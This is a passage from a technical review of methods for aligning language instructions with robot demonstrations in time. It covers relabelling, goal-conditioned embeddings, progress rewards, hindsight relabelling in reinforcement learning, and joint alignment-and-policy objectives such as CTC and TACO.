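4. Train the policy to predict the robot's observations and actions at those steps.

The policy also learns to estimate how far through the video it is, so it doesn't need the alignment when it runs on a new task.

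The alignment differed from hand-marked moments by an average of 0.6% of the task's duration, while matching by relative clock time was off by 7.9%. For a 30-second task, those errors are about 0.2 and 2.4 seconds. The effect on control was large. The success rates come from 20 trials per task, on tasks whose skills were absent from the training data.

| What the policy receives and predicts | Success rate |
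|---|---|
| Whole video, ordinary prediction target | 21% |
| Part of the video chosen by clock time | 29% |
| Part of the video chosen by alignment | 45% |
| The same, with the prediction target also chosen by alignment | 62% |

This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that correcting the timing of training data can improve control. But aligning these recordings is easier than aligning a teacher's labels. Both recordings show the same task from start to finish, so HOST doesn't need to drop unmatched parts, and both are rich image sequences, which provide much more to align than a three-sentence sketch. All the tests used a single robot platform.

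Aligning recordings with each other could still help with language indirectly. *Synchronization of Multiple Videos* (Naaman, Shapira Weber and Freifeld, 2025) maps all videos of an action onto one shared timeline, labels that timeline, and transfers the labels to new videos. For robots, a few carefully timed recordings could supply labels for many others, provided the task always proceeds the same way. The method also avoids aligning every pair of videos, which is slow because DTW's running time grows with the product of their lengths. Aligning language labels takes little computation by comparison, since even 60 sentences and 600 clips make a grid of only 36,000 cells.

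### Order helps chaining more than recombination

Late labels harm chaining mainly by attaching the wrong instruction to the transitions between subtasks. A monotonic alignment can match the transition clips to the right instruction again, and the correctly labeled windows on both sides help locate the boundary. With dropping, the pause between two subtasks no longer counts as an example of either. A cloned policy should therefore chain instructions better, unless the drop cost is so low that the start of each subtask is dropped too. This is an inference from how cloning works, because none of these experiments scored a policy on chains of instructions. Taking the match costs from the policy's own action probabilities would connect alignment more closely to control, as in methods that sum over alignments while training a policy.

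Order constrains recombination much less, because the alignment treats each sentence as a unit. In D3TW, the subtasks come from a fixed list, and replacing their names with arbitrary numbers would leave the loss unchanged. Such a loss doesn't require "push the red block" and "push the blue block" to have anything in common, and an action missing from the list has no output. Drop-DTW accepts free text, but in its localisation experiments the sentence vectors come from MIL-NCE's text encoder, which ignores word order. Training adjusts only the video side, so any understanding of a new combination of words has to come from that encoder.

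A fixed order of subtasks can even make the words unnecessary. If every recording shows the drawer opening, then the block being picked up, then the block going into the drawer, a network that sees enough of the recording can get every boundary right from the sentences' positions alone, without learning what "pick up" looks like. Recordings with the same subtasks in different orders remove this shortcut and also train the policy on transitions it would otherwise never see.

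Changing the wrong sketches may be the best way to encourage recombination. If a wrong sketch differs from the correct one only in "blue" for "red", or "close" for "open", the model has to connect that word to something in the video. Chang and colleagues drew their wrong sketches at random, so most probably differed in much more than one word. Cleaner windows should still help indirectly by giving each word a more stable meaning.

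## Turning an aligned video-language model into a policy

A video-language model can score how well a finished clip fits a sentence, but a robot must choose its next motor command from only the current camera image. The score could rank possible futures, but the robot would still need a way to predict which motor commands lead to which future, and narrated video contains no record of motor commands to learn this from.

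Robotics researchers have bridged this gap in three ways. They have used the model to label recorded robot trajectories for a policy to imitate, fed the model's vector for an instruction into the policy, and used the model's score as a reward so that the agent learns the actions by trial and error. Timing errors can return at a different point in each case.

### Relabelling demonstrations

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started from 80,000 demonstrations in which people steered a real robot around an office kitchen, following one of 551 fixed commands. A command such as "pick up the coke can" omits much of what the recording shows, for instance that the can was the leftmost of three. Their method, DIAL, adds such descriptions:

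1. Annotators look at the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and write how to command a robot to get from one to the other.
2. A contrastive loss fine-tunes CLIP to match each pair of frames with its sentence.
3. The fine-tuned model scores every demonstration against 18,719 candidate sentences, some from the annotators and some from the language model GPT-3.
4. Sentences that score well enough become extra labels, and a policy clones the demonstrations under both old and new labels.

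Xiao and colleagues tested each policy in 80 trials on 60 instructions that were not in its training data. The success rate was 42.5% without the extra labels and 60.0% with them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Varying the existing instructions without looking at the images, for example with synonyms, lowered the success rate to between 27.5% and 33.8%.

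The team also compared two rules for accepting a label. One keeps the $k$ best sentences for each demonstration. The other converts the similarities $d_l$ into probabilities over all candidates,

$$P(l)=\frac{e^{d_l/\alpha}}{\sum_{l'}e^{d_{l'}/\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, and keeps every sentence with a probability of at least $p$. A demonstration can then receive no new label at all.

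| Rule | New labelled episodes | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| $p = 0.1$ | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| $p = 0.2$ | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| $p = 0.3$ | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The largest dataset gave the worst policy, and the smallest came close to the best. Leaving a demonstration without a new label seems better than forcing one on it. The threshold has a flaw, though, because paraphrases split the probability between them. If six sentences describe a demonstration equally well, each gets at most a sixth, and none passes a threshold of 0.2.

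Each recording in DIAL was already a single task, so the threshold only had to select sentences. In a long recording, it would have to select windows too. In the six-clip example, a window over clips 1 and 2 and a window over clips 1 to 3 both start with the drawer closed and end with it open. A model that compares only the first and last frames will score them almost equally, so the threshold will tend to accept both, and the policy will also learn to idle when given the instruction to open the drawer. A model fine-tuned on late labels would do worse, because it would score late windows higher and reproduce the delay in every recording it labelled.

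### Why a wrong label costs more than a useless one

DIAL can only choose labels from a list of sentences, whereas *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino et al., 2023) uses a model that generates them. The agent lived in a simulated house and could already lift objects, but the team had removed the names of ten test objects from its training data. The agent produced about 10,000 trajectories under the instruction "Lift an object". The team then gave Flamingo, a vision-language model that generates text, the last image of each trajectory and the question "What is this object?" Flamingo's answer became the new instruction, and the team trained the agent on the last five seconds of the trajectory by behavioral cloning.

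The agent lifted the requested object 7.1% of the time before this training and 64.4% after it. With perfect labels from the simulator, it reached 97.9%. Sumers and colleagues then gave Flamingo 32 labelled examples to improve its answers.

| Labels | Contain the right name | Success | Success after dropping the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |
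| From the simulator | all | 97.9% | not tested |

Giving Flamingo examples made its labels more accurate but made the agent trained on them worse. Without examples, its mistakes were mostly irrelevant phrases that matched none of the ten object names, so they did little harm. With examples, it guessed one of the ten names when uncertain, and a wrong guess taught the agent, for example, to lift a car when asked for a plane. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision (the share of correct labels among those naming a test object) predicted the agent's success far better than accuracy across all trajectories.

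The mixture formula for cloning predicts this. The contamination $e$ counts only steps that are labelled with one instruction but belong to another, so an irrelevant label adds nothing to it. Late labels are harmful because they attach a real instruction, such as "pick up the red block", to a different real behaviour.

Filtering by confidence helped here, but Miech and colleagues found that filtering HowTo100M by the model's own scores hurt retrieval. One likely reason is that Flamingo was not trained on the labels it filtered, so it could not reinforce its own mistakes.

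The final image was reliable because each episode ended as soon as the agent lifted something. If the recording had continued for a few seconds, the object might have been back on the floor and another one in view. Sumers and colleagues also didn't test recombination. They relabelled one set of trajectories by object name and again by colour, and trained a separate agent on each set of labels. The agents reached 83.0% and 80.6%, but neither was tested on instructions that combine colour and object name, such as "a red plane".

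### Matching an instruction to a change

Relabelling uses the video-language model only to prepare data. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, instead connected its embedding directly to the policy, in a method called GRIF. They had 7,000 robot trajectories with instructions and 47,000 without. One network, $f$, encodes the instruction $l$, and another, $h$, encodes the start image $s_0$ together with the goal image $g$. A contrastive loss on the labelled trajectories trains both, with the similarity

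$$\cos\big(f(l),\,h(s_0,g)\big)$$

as its score. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ then clones all the trajectories, with $z=f(l)$ where an instruction exists and $z=h(s_0,g)$ where it doesn't. At test time, it receives only the instruction.

Encoding both images matters because an instruction usually describes a change. "Move the pan to the left" doesn't describe any single picture. When Myers and colleagues removed the start image, the policy failed almost completely.

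The evaluation covered 15 unseen instructions in three scenes. A policy cloned only from the labelled trajectories completed none of them. GRIF did significantly better than every baseline on eight instructions and about as well as the best baseline on the other seven. For example, it moved the pan to the front in all ten trials, compared with six for a version of Lynch and Sermanet's method. The instructions were new, but the 47,000 unlabelled trajectories may well have included similar behaviour, so the results are better evidence that GRIF can interpret new sentences than that it can recombine skills.

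GRIF is unusually tolerant of mistimed labels because it never compares the frames between the start and end of a window. Suppose the described behaviour runs from time $b$ to time $e$, the previous behaviour ended at $p$, and the next one starts at $n$. Any window that starts between $p$ and $b$ and ends between $e$ and $n$ shows the same change in the objects. For example, the label for "open the drawer" could end anywhere in the idle clip and still describe the same change.

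Outside those limits, the loss no longer tolerates mistimed labels. The late label "pick up the red block" covers clips 5 and 6, so its window ends with the block in the drawer, and the loss ties "pick up" to the change produced by putting something away. An embedding that averages over the window would still get half its evidence from clip 5, where the robot picks up the block. GRIF is therefore riskier when behaviours follow one another immediately than when pauses separate them. As in Lynch and Sermanet's work, the goal images protect the policy's motor skills, but they can't correct a mistaken meaning of "pick up".

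Endpoints also cannot capture some instructions, a weakness DIAL shares. Myers and colleagues give the example of "pour the water slowly". Another is opening and then closing a drawer, which leaves no change to encode.

### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a score can guide an agent without recorded actions, because the agent tries actions and keeps those that lead to higher scores. Recent work mostly trains or prompts a model to judge progress, which gives feedback before the task is finished:

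- *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes three rewards: whether the current image shows progress compared with an earlier one, which of eleven progress levels it has reached, and whether the task is complete.
- *TOPReward* (2026) needs no extra training. It takes the video so far and uses the probability that a pretrained video-language model assigns to the task being complete. The reward also supports a form of cloning that gives more weight to better demonstrations.
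- *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes Robometer, which learns progress, success and preferences between trajectories together, and Video-Language Critic, which learns scalar rewards from successful and failed clips.

Timing matters because of what an agent does with the score. Suppose the reward at each step is the rise in the score, $r_t=s_{t+1}-s_t$. Without discounting, the total over an episode is

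$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = s_T-s_0,$$

so only the final score counts. If "pick up the red block" scores 0.8 when the gripper reaches the block and 0.7 when it lifts it, the best strategy is to reach for the block and stop. If the score peaks late, when the block is already in the drawer, the best strategy is to put it there. A cloned policy copies errors roughly as often as they occur in the data, but reinforcement learning actively searches for the highest reward, so one badly timed peak can determine the whole behaviour.

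*RoboCLIP* (2023) shows an earlier failure of this sort. Its reward was the similarity between the agent's video and a demonstration or description. In harder environments, the policy sometimes approached the right object but did not finish the task. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration with actions made these policies fully successful. A similarity score that depends mostly on the right object and hand being in view would cause the policy to stop short in this way, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

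Training that tolerates mistimed labels may make the problem worse. A loss that accepts clips from well before and after an event as matches does little to teach the model to score the moment of completion above the approach. The resulting scores are fine for finding a video, but as a reward they give the agent little incentive to finish.

Progress labels can also contain timing errors. *Large Reward Models* bases its eleven levels on normalised time, so a frame halfway through the training clip counts as half done. In the late window for "pick up the red block", this rule gives a progress of 0.5 when the block is in the air and 1 when it is in the drawer. Even with correct boundaries, the labels keep rising when the robot pauses or drops the block. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) criticises the related assumption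 that a video moves steadily towards its instruction until the last frame, and proposes weaker requirements of order and continuity. *Grana* (2026) resets progress on the current subtask after a failure but keeps the credit for completed ones. This handles setbacks well, but the credit depends on the marked boundaries between subtasks, so a late boundary would still assign it at the wrong time.

### Relabelling failures during reinforcement learning

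Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, combined relabelling with reinforcement learning for vision-language-action models. Their starting point was GRPO, an algorithm that has the policy attempt one instruction several times and compares the results. Attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\delta},$$

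where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant. The policy makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even if one attempt put the wrong object in the right bowl.

The new method, LfH, works on groups with an average reward below 0.8:

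1. Pick one failed attempt at random.
2. Show its video and a list of the objects in the scene to a vision-language model, which writes an instruction for what the robot did or answers "Nothing".
3. Have the model judge all eight attempts against this new instruction, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
4. Update the policy on both the original group and the relabelled one.

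A model asked to describe a video will usually produce some instruction, even if the arm only hovered. The object list and the options to abstain address the ungrounded labels that result. Removing any of the three reduced the gains.

Another problem is that the robot chose its actions while following the original instruction $g$, whereas the update treats them as attempts at the new one, $g'$. The exact correction weights step $t$ by

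$$\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid o_k,g')}{\pi(a_k\mid o_k,g)},$$

where $o_k$ is the observation. Such products become useless over long trajectories. Even a ratio of 0.94 at every step would shrink to about $2\times10^{-12}$ after 436 steps, close to the median the team measured. LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step, with the updated policy on top and the one that collected the data below. This ignores how the change of instruction would have altered the earlier steps, so it is biased, but it is much more stable. Versions with the full product did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

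Xu and colleagues tested LfH on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark, using tasks that keep familiar scenes and objects but change the required object, action or final state. LfH took 6 training steps to match the final performance that GRPO reached in about 30. It also beat GRPO with Robometer's progress rewards, which can only reward progress on the original instruction. The main measure was the gain relative to each task's initial success rate, averaged over tasks. This gives more weight to tasks that start near zero, since a rise from 2% to 10% counts four times as much as one from 50% to 100%.

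The results on a real robot arm are easier to interpret, but they cover only one task, putting a green container in a bowl. After training on nine other tasks, the policy never succeeded at this one and often grabbed a roll of tape instead. After 160 attempts, LfH reached 56% success and GRPO 22%.

LfH depended on pairing each instruction with the right behaviour. It raised the robot's success at closing a microwave from zero to 94%, but when the team shuffled the new instructions between groups, leaving the trajectories and rewards unchanged, success fell back to zero. Shuffling is a much more severe error than a delay of a few seconds, so this result doesn't show how much delay the method can tolerate.

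LfH labels the whole attempt, so it doesn't have to choose a window, and it gives every step the same advantage. An attempt containing several behaviours would still get one short instruction, and all its steps would be credited to that instruction. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) addresses part of this problem in navigation by describing the whole path instead of just the end state, and checking that the description fits.

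The LfH results are weaker evidence of recombination than they first appear. The changed tasks were new when training began, but the policy then practised those same instructions and received rewards for completing them. In a fairer test, policies trained on one set of tasks attempted eight instructions from another set. LfH did better than GRPO on five, equally well on two and worse on one.

### Building longer instructions from shorter ones

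The hope in LfH is that the policy will combine what it learns from simpler tasks. *SPRINT* (Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues, 2023) creates the combinations directly. It starts with long trajectories that annotators have divided into labelled windows, and adds training tasks in two ways.

The simpler way is to merge neighbouring windows and have a language model summarise their instructions, so "put a mug in the coffee machine" and "push the brew button" become "make coffee". The merged window is a real recording of the longer task. In ALFRED, a household simulator, merging increased the number of instructions 2.5 times.

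The other way chains windows from different trajectories. Suppose window A shows the robot cleaning a mug and window B, from another recording, shows it putting a mug in the coffee machine. Both windows get the label "A and B", but no recording shows the transition between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the policy by reinforcement learning on the stored data, with a reward of 1 at the end of B and a reward of

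$$Q(s_A,a_A,l_B)$$

at the end of A. Here $s_A$ and $a_A$ are A's last state and action, and $Q$ is the model's estimate of how likely the robot is to complete instruction $l_B$ from there. If A ends in a state from which B is possible, finishing A earns a high reward.

The ALFRED evaluation used 100 unseen tasks and a set of tasks longer than any in training. Scores reflect how many subtasks the agent completed.

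| Training data | Unseen instructions | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, merged and chained | 1.94 | 4.40 |
| Original and merged | 1.75 | 3.98 |
| Merged and chained, but with zero reward at the end of A | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Original only | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Merging accounts for most of the gain. Chaining adds a little, but it seriously hurts performance if the end of A earns no reward. On single-step tasks, SPRINT did about as well as most of the alternatives, so it mainly helps with longer sequences. After fine-tuning on 25 real-robot demonstrations per task, SPRINT completed an eight-step task in two of five trials, only one more than a policy cloned from joined-up instructions.

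Merging also makes timing errors matter less. In the six-clip example, half of the late window for "pick up the red block" shows the wrong behaviour. Merging it with "open the drawer" gives a window over clips 2 to 6, in which only clip 6 is wrong. The boundary between the two instructions no longer matters. But the reward still goes to the last step, where the block is already in the drawer, and reinforcement learning passes the value of that step back to all the steps that led to it. Chaining is more sensitive to timing errors because it also relies on the last state of A.

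SPRINT creates new sequences of known instructions, which helps the policy chain tasks far more than it helps it apply the verb from one instruction to the object from another. For example, joining "push the red block" and "lift the blue block" with "and" doesn't teach the policy to push the blue block. SPRINT also doesn't split long instructions into shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this would require finding the split points in the agent's observations, a problem known as automatic subtask segmentation.

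### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared policies that differ only in whether their embedding was trained with a misalignment-tolerant objective or an exact-window one. Existing comparisons vary other parts of the setup. *RoboCLIP* replaced its video-language model with an untrained copy and with CLIP, which encodes single images and was trained on different data. GRIF tested removing the start image, the contrastive loss or the pretraining, but used the same windows throughout.

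In *SWAM*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict video and robot actions together, and found that detailed, well-aligned descriptions improved control in unfamiliar settings. They varied the labels but did not test whether a more tolerant loss could make up for poor ones.

A direct test would be fairly simple in a simulator that records the true instruction at every step. Researchers could delay the labels by a known amount, train one embedding on the delayed windows and another with bags of neighbouring labels, and freeze both. They could then train the same policy on each embedding, using correctly timed demonstrations so that any difference came from the embedding. Repeating the test with demonstrations whose labels are also delayed would show whether the better embedding still helps. The mixture formula suggests that it would help much less.

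## Aligning instructions and learning the policy in one objective

A policy that already predicts some of the recorded actions can provide evidence about timing. If the policy for "open the drawer" predicts the robot's movements well in clips 1 and 2 but badly in clip 4, the opening has probably ended by clip 4. A method that chooses the label boundaries before cloning the policy can't use this evidence.

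Learning the alignment and the policy together requires trajectories with recorded actions, each paired with a task sketch. As in dynamic time warping, late labels do no harm if they are in the right order. Unlike most research on narrated video, the experiments concern control, or at least segmenting an agent's own actions.

### Summing over every segmentation

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues developed for speech recognition in 2006, trains a network on sequences whose labels are in the right order but have no times. In the version without gaps, each step gets exactly one label, each label gets at least one step, and the labels keep their order. A recording of $T$ steps has $T-1$ places where the label can change, and $L$ labels need $L-1$ changes, so the number of possible segmentations is

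$$\binom{T-1}{L-1}.$$

There are 10 ways to divide six clips into three consecutive segments, one for each label in order. Dynamic time warping allows 61 paths for the same example because it can match one clip to several labels. With 64 steps and five labels, there are 595,665 ways to divide the steps.

CTC doesn't choose among them. If the network gives label $b$ the probability $p_t(b)$ at step $t$, the probability of the sketch $b_1,\dots,b_L$ is the sum over the set $Z$ of all valid segmentations $\zeta$,

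$$\sum_{\zeta\in Z}\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\zeta_t),$$

and training maximises this sum. Dynamic programming makes it cheap to compute. Let $\alpha_t(l)$ be the total probability of all partial segmentations that have reached the $l$-th label at step $t$. Each of them was at either label $l$ or label $l-1$ one step earlier, so

$$\alpha_t(l)=p_t(b_l)\,[\alpha_{t-1}(l)+\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)].$$

For the longer example, this means filling in 320 cells instead of listing 595,665 segmentations.

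CTC has a serious weakness as a way of finding boundaries for a policy. Suppose the network takes the whole recording as input and labels clip 1 "open the drawer", clips 2 to 5 "pick up the red block" and clip 6 "put it in the drawer", all with certainty. The sketch then has a probability of 1, even though two of the labels are wrong. This hardly matters in speech recognition, where the user only wants the words in the right order, but training a policy requires knowing which actions belong to which label.

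### Making the actions part of the likelihood

*TACO* (temporal alignment for control; Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2018) added the recorded actions to the objective. The algorithm trains a separate policy $\pi_b$ for each kind of subtask $b$. Each policy can also choose a stop action, which hands control to the next subtask in the sketch. Demonstrations don't contain stop actions, so the model has to infer when they should have occurred.

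TACO maximises the joint likelihood of the sketch and the actions, given the states:

$$p(b_{1:L},a_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T})=\sum_{\zeta\in Z}p(\zeta\mid s_{1:T})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\zeta_t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The factor $p(\zeta\mid s_{1:T})$ is the probability that the policies stop where segmentation $\zeta$ requires them to and nowhere else. The product after it measures how well the policies would predict the actions if $\zeta$ were correct. Behavioural cloning maximises this same quantity.

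A recursion like the one for CTC computes the sum. At step $t$, the robot can be carrying out subtask $l$ for only two reasons: it was already doing so and did not stop, or it was carrying out subtask $l-1$ and stopped. In both cases, the policy for $l$ must then produce the recorded action. Writing $\pi_l$ for the policy of the $l$-th subtask in the sketch, this gives

$$\alpha_t(l)=\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)\Big[\alpha_{t-1}(l)\big(1-\pi_l(\text{stop}\mid s_t)\big)+\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{stop}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

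The recursion starts with $\alpha_1(1)=\pi_1(a_1\mid s_1)$ and zero for every other subtask. The last cell, $\alpha_T(L)$, is the joint likelihood.

The gradient shows what each policy learns from each step. A segmentation's likelihood contains the factor $\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)$ only if subtask $l$ is active at step $t$. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\alpha_T(L)}{\partial\log\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)}=w_t(l),$$

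where $w_t(l)$ is the share of the total likelihood that belongs to segmentations with $l$ active at $t$. TACO is thus behavioural cloning with weighted examples. If the true boundaries were available, every weight would be 0 or 1.

This objective is closely related to soft-DTW, which also divides credit among whole alignments. Soft-DTW would give the same loss if it used match costs of $-\log\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)$, a smoothing constant of 1, and extra costs for stopping or continuing, and if it allowed at most one sentence per clip. The important difference from the video methods is that the costs come from the policy that will control the robot.

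### The six clips under joint training

Suppose each of three partly trained policies gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8 in clips from its own subtask and 0.1 in clips from another subtask. In the idle clip, all three give it 0.2. Every stop probability is ½ to keep the arithmetic simple.

The recursion starts with $\alpha_1(1)=0.8$. For clip 2, continuing with "open the drawer" gives $0.8\times0.8\times½=0.32$, while switching to "pick up the red block" gives $0.1\times0.8\times½=0.04$. The right-hand side of this table shows the weights computed from the completed recursion. The left-hand side shows the weights for untrained policies that give every action the same probability, which makes all 10 segmentations equally likely.

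| Clip | Open, untrained | Pick up, untrained | Put in, untrained | Open, partly trained | Pick up, partly trained | Put in, partly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 (idle) | 30% | 60% | 10% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

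Before any training, the weights already assign four of the five clips with a described behaviour mostly to the right subtask, based on order alone. As the policies learn from these clips, they get better at predicting the actions in their own subtasks, which sharpens the weights.

TACO assumes that subtasks follow one another without a pause, so it has to assign the idle clip to the neighbouring subtasks, and here each gets about half the weight. This does little harm to "open the drawer" if the policy learns to stop once the drawer is open. It is worse for "pick up the red block", because the policy will start in exactly this state, and its only other examples there are the first moments of the real movement. If pauses are long, the idle steps can outweigh those moments even at half weight, and the policy may wait a long time before it starts.

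### Why aligning first and cloning afterwards can fail

Shiarlis and colleagues compared TACO with a two-stage method, CTC-BC. They first trained a CTC network and labelled each step with its most likely subtask. They then used behavioural cloning to train one policy per subtask on the steps with that label. In a simple navigation task, the better version of the CTC network labelled 89% of steps correctly, but the resulting policies performed poorly.

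Shiarlis and colleagues attribute this to alignment errors near a switch, which give a policy contradictory examples at similar states. This is much the same explanation as the one from the mixture formula. Their policies for continuous actions minimise squared error and so average the contradictory actions, which means an 11% error rate can do much more damage than one might expect.

Joint training can correct a misplaced boundary between subtasks. Suppose some steps labeled "open the drawer" show the robot reaching for the block after the drawer is open, while in other recordings they show it closing the drawer or pressing a button. The policy then has conflicting examples at nearly the same state and predicts each action badly. Assigning those steps to the next subtask raises the likelihood, so training moves the boundary earlier.

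As with bags of candidate labels, the correction depends on this variety in subtask order. If the order never changes, a flexible policy for "open the drawer" can also learn to reach for the block, and a segmentation with the boundary in the wrong place can have as high a likelihood as the correct one. The subtasks would still work in the original order, so the error would appear only when somebody asked for a new order.

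### Four domains and full supervision

TACO's experiments covered four simulated domains, all with subtasks in varying orders:

- In Nav-World, a point moves between four coloured destinations in the order given by the sketch. Training sketches have three destinations and test sketches have four.
- Craft is a small world where an agent collects materials and uses them, for example getting wood and taking it to a workbench to make planks. Sketches have two to four subtasks, and the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.
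- In Dial, a robot arm with six joints presses the digits of a PIN on a large keypad. It trains on four-digit PINs, with the digits shuffled in every demonstration, and the main test uses five-digit PINs on a standard keypad layout that never appeared in training.
- A second version of Dial keeps the digits in place but gives the policy camera images instead of joint angles and distances.

The table gives the percentage of steps assigned to the correct subtask in new recordings. For full supervision, Shiarlis and colleagues cloned the policies from correctly segmented demonstrations, then used TACO's recursion to align the new recordings.

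| Domain | TACO | CTC, feedforward network | CTC, recurrent network | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nav-World | 95.3 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 94.6 |
| Craft | 95.6 | 41.4 | 57.1 | 99.4 |
| Dial, joint angles | 98.9 | 31.4 | 28.6 | 98.7 |
| Dial, images | 99.0 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 98.2 |

(Another table in the paper puts CTC above 90% on the joint-angle version of Dial. This contradicts the accompanying text, which reports that CTC could not align those recordings.)

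In the control results, TACO with enough demonstrations approached full supervision in Nav-World and matched or exceeded it in Craft. CTC-BC completed no PINs in either version of Dial, although it labelled 84.6% of steps correctly in one of them. TACO and full supervision both completed most of the digits there.

On the joint-angle version, TACO even outperformed full supervision with 1,000 or 1,200 demonstrations. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that training over many possible alignments exposes each policy to more data and reduces overfitting. They note that the fully supervised policies aligned new recordings less accurately, but the difference on this task is only 0.2 points, and in Craft the fully supervised policies aligned them more accurately. TACO's advantage may be real, but this explanation for it needs better evidence.

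TACO's accuracy fell as the PINs grew longer, though more slowly than accuracy under full supervision. Some decline is unavoidable. If the robot had an independent 98% chance of entering each digit correctly, it would complete about 90% of five-digit PINs and 82% of ten-digit ones. Unlike CALVIN, this test of chaining requires the policies to stop by themselves.

However, TACO differs from CTC-BC in two ways, and the experiments don't separate their effects. TACO trains alignment and policy together, and it weights each step across several subtasks instead of assigning it to one. Shiarlis and colleagues derived a version of CTC-BC that also uses weights, but they tested only the version that uses the single most likely alignment. Some of TACO's advantage could therefore come from the weights alone.

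### Early collapse and a poor re-run

The weights $w_t(l)$ can concentrate on one policy too soon. If one policy happens to assign each of 40 steps a probability 10% higher than its neighbour does, the segmentation that gives it those steps becomes about 45 times as likely ($1.1^{40}\approx45$). That policy then gets nearly all the weight for those steps and improves on them, while its neighbour gets almost no training on them. One candidate can gain a similar early lead in multiple-instance learning, but here the advantage compounds over many steps.

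Shiarlis and colleagues used dropout to limit the problem. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during each training pass, and applying it to the part that predicts stopping makes the model try different segmentations. The dropout rate falls as training proceeds. They report that this approach greatly improved results in the larger domains.

An independent experiment suggests that the method may be hard to train. Rivera, Popek and colleagues (2020), in *PICO*, ran the open-source TACO code as a baseline for their own algorithm. On the Dial task, they generated the data with the code's default settings and trained on 1,200 demonstrations. The CTC networks labelled 29% to 31% of steps correctly, almost the same as originally reported. But TACO reached only 47%, compared with 98.9% in the original paper, and a recurrent version failed to train. On another simulated arm, with recordings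 of 1,000 to 1,800 steps, TACO reached 74%.

The reason for the gap is unclear, but it may be the settings, since researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. PICO scored 65% on Dial and 96% on the other arm without sketches, but this comparison isn't fair to TACO, because Rivera and colleagues had first trained PICO's subtask policies on correctly labelled data. Still, a method that drops from 99% to 47% when other researchers run it is not yet a dependable way to replace boundary labels.

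### Incomplete sketches

A sketch must include every step, in order. Suppose the teacher in the six-clip example forgets to mention picking up the block. TACO then has to divide all six clips between "open the drawer" and "put it in the drawer". The second policy will probably learn to pick up the block as well, which may be useful if the block is usually on the desk. But "put it in the drawer" then refers to both behaviours in this recording and only one in recordings where the teacher mentions picking up the block.

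A sentence with no matching behaviour is worse, because the recursion requires every subtask to last at least one step. If the teacher says "close the drawer" at the end but the robot never does so, the last clip goes to the wrong policy. Two sentences in the wrong order cause similar damage. Shiarlis and colleagues list relaxing the order requirement as a goal for future work.

Adding an optional "idle" subtask between every pair of instructions would be a natural way to handle pauses. The original form of CTC similarly allows a blank label between the others. For a policy, though, the idle subtask would need its own model of the robot's actions. If that model is too flexible, it can predict ordinary movements as well as pauses, and steps that belong to the named subtasks can be labeled idle. Choosing how flexible to make it is like choosing the drop cost in an alignment that can leave steps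 unmatched.

### From a list of policies to instructions in words

TACO can run familiar subtasks in a new order, but it can't combine words within an instruction. Its subtasks come from a fixed list, as in D3TW, but in TACO each one also has its own policy, so nothing in the model represents "push" or "blue" separately. Shiarlis and colleagues acknowledge that their sketches are unlike natural human communication and suggest combining TACO with models that process language.

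The recursion would not have to change much. A single policy $\pi(a\mid s,l)$ that takes the sentence $l$ as input could replace the separate policies and provide both the action and stop probabilities. Two instructions with the same verb would then share parameters, although this alone doesn't guarantee that the policy learns what the verb means.

*Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) trains a language-conditioned policy of this kind with a different method, called (SL)³. A controller turns a goal such as "slice a tomato" into a sequence of subtask sentences, and an executor turns each sentence into actions and then stops. Every demonstration comes with its goal, but only some have subtask sentences, and none mark the boundaries between subtasks.

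Training repeats three steps:

1. Segment every demonstration, choosing the boundaries under which the current executor gives the recorded actions the highest probability.
2. Label the segments of demonstrations that have no sentences. A separate network proposes a sentence from the goal, the actions in the segment and the actions in the next one.
3. Train the controller, the executor and the labelling network on the resulting segments and sentences.

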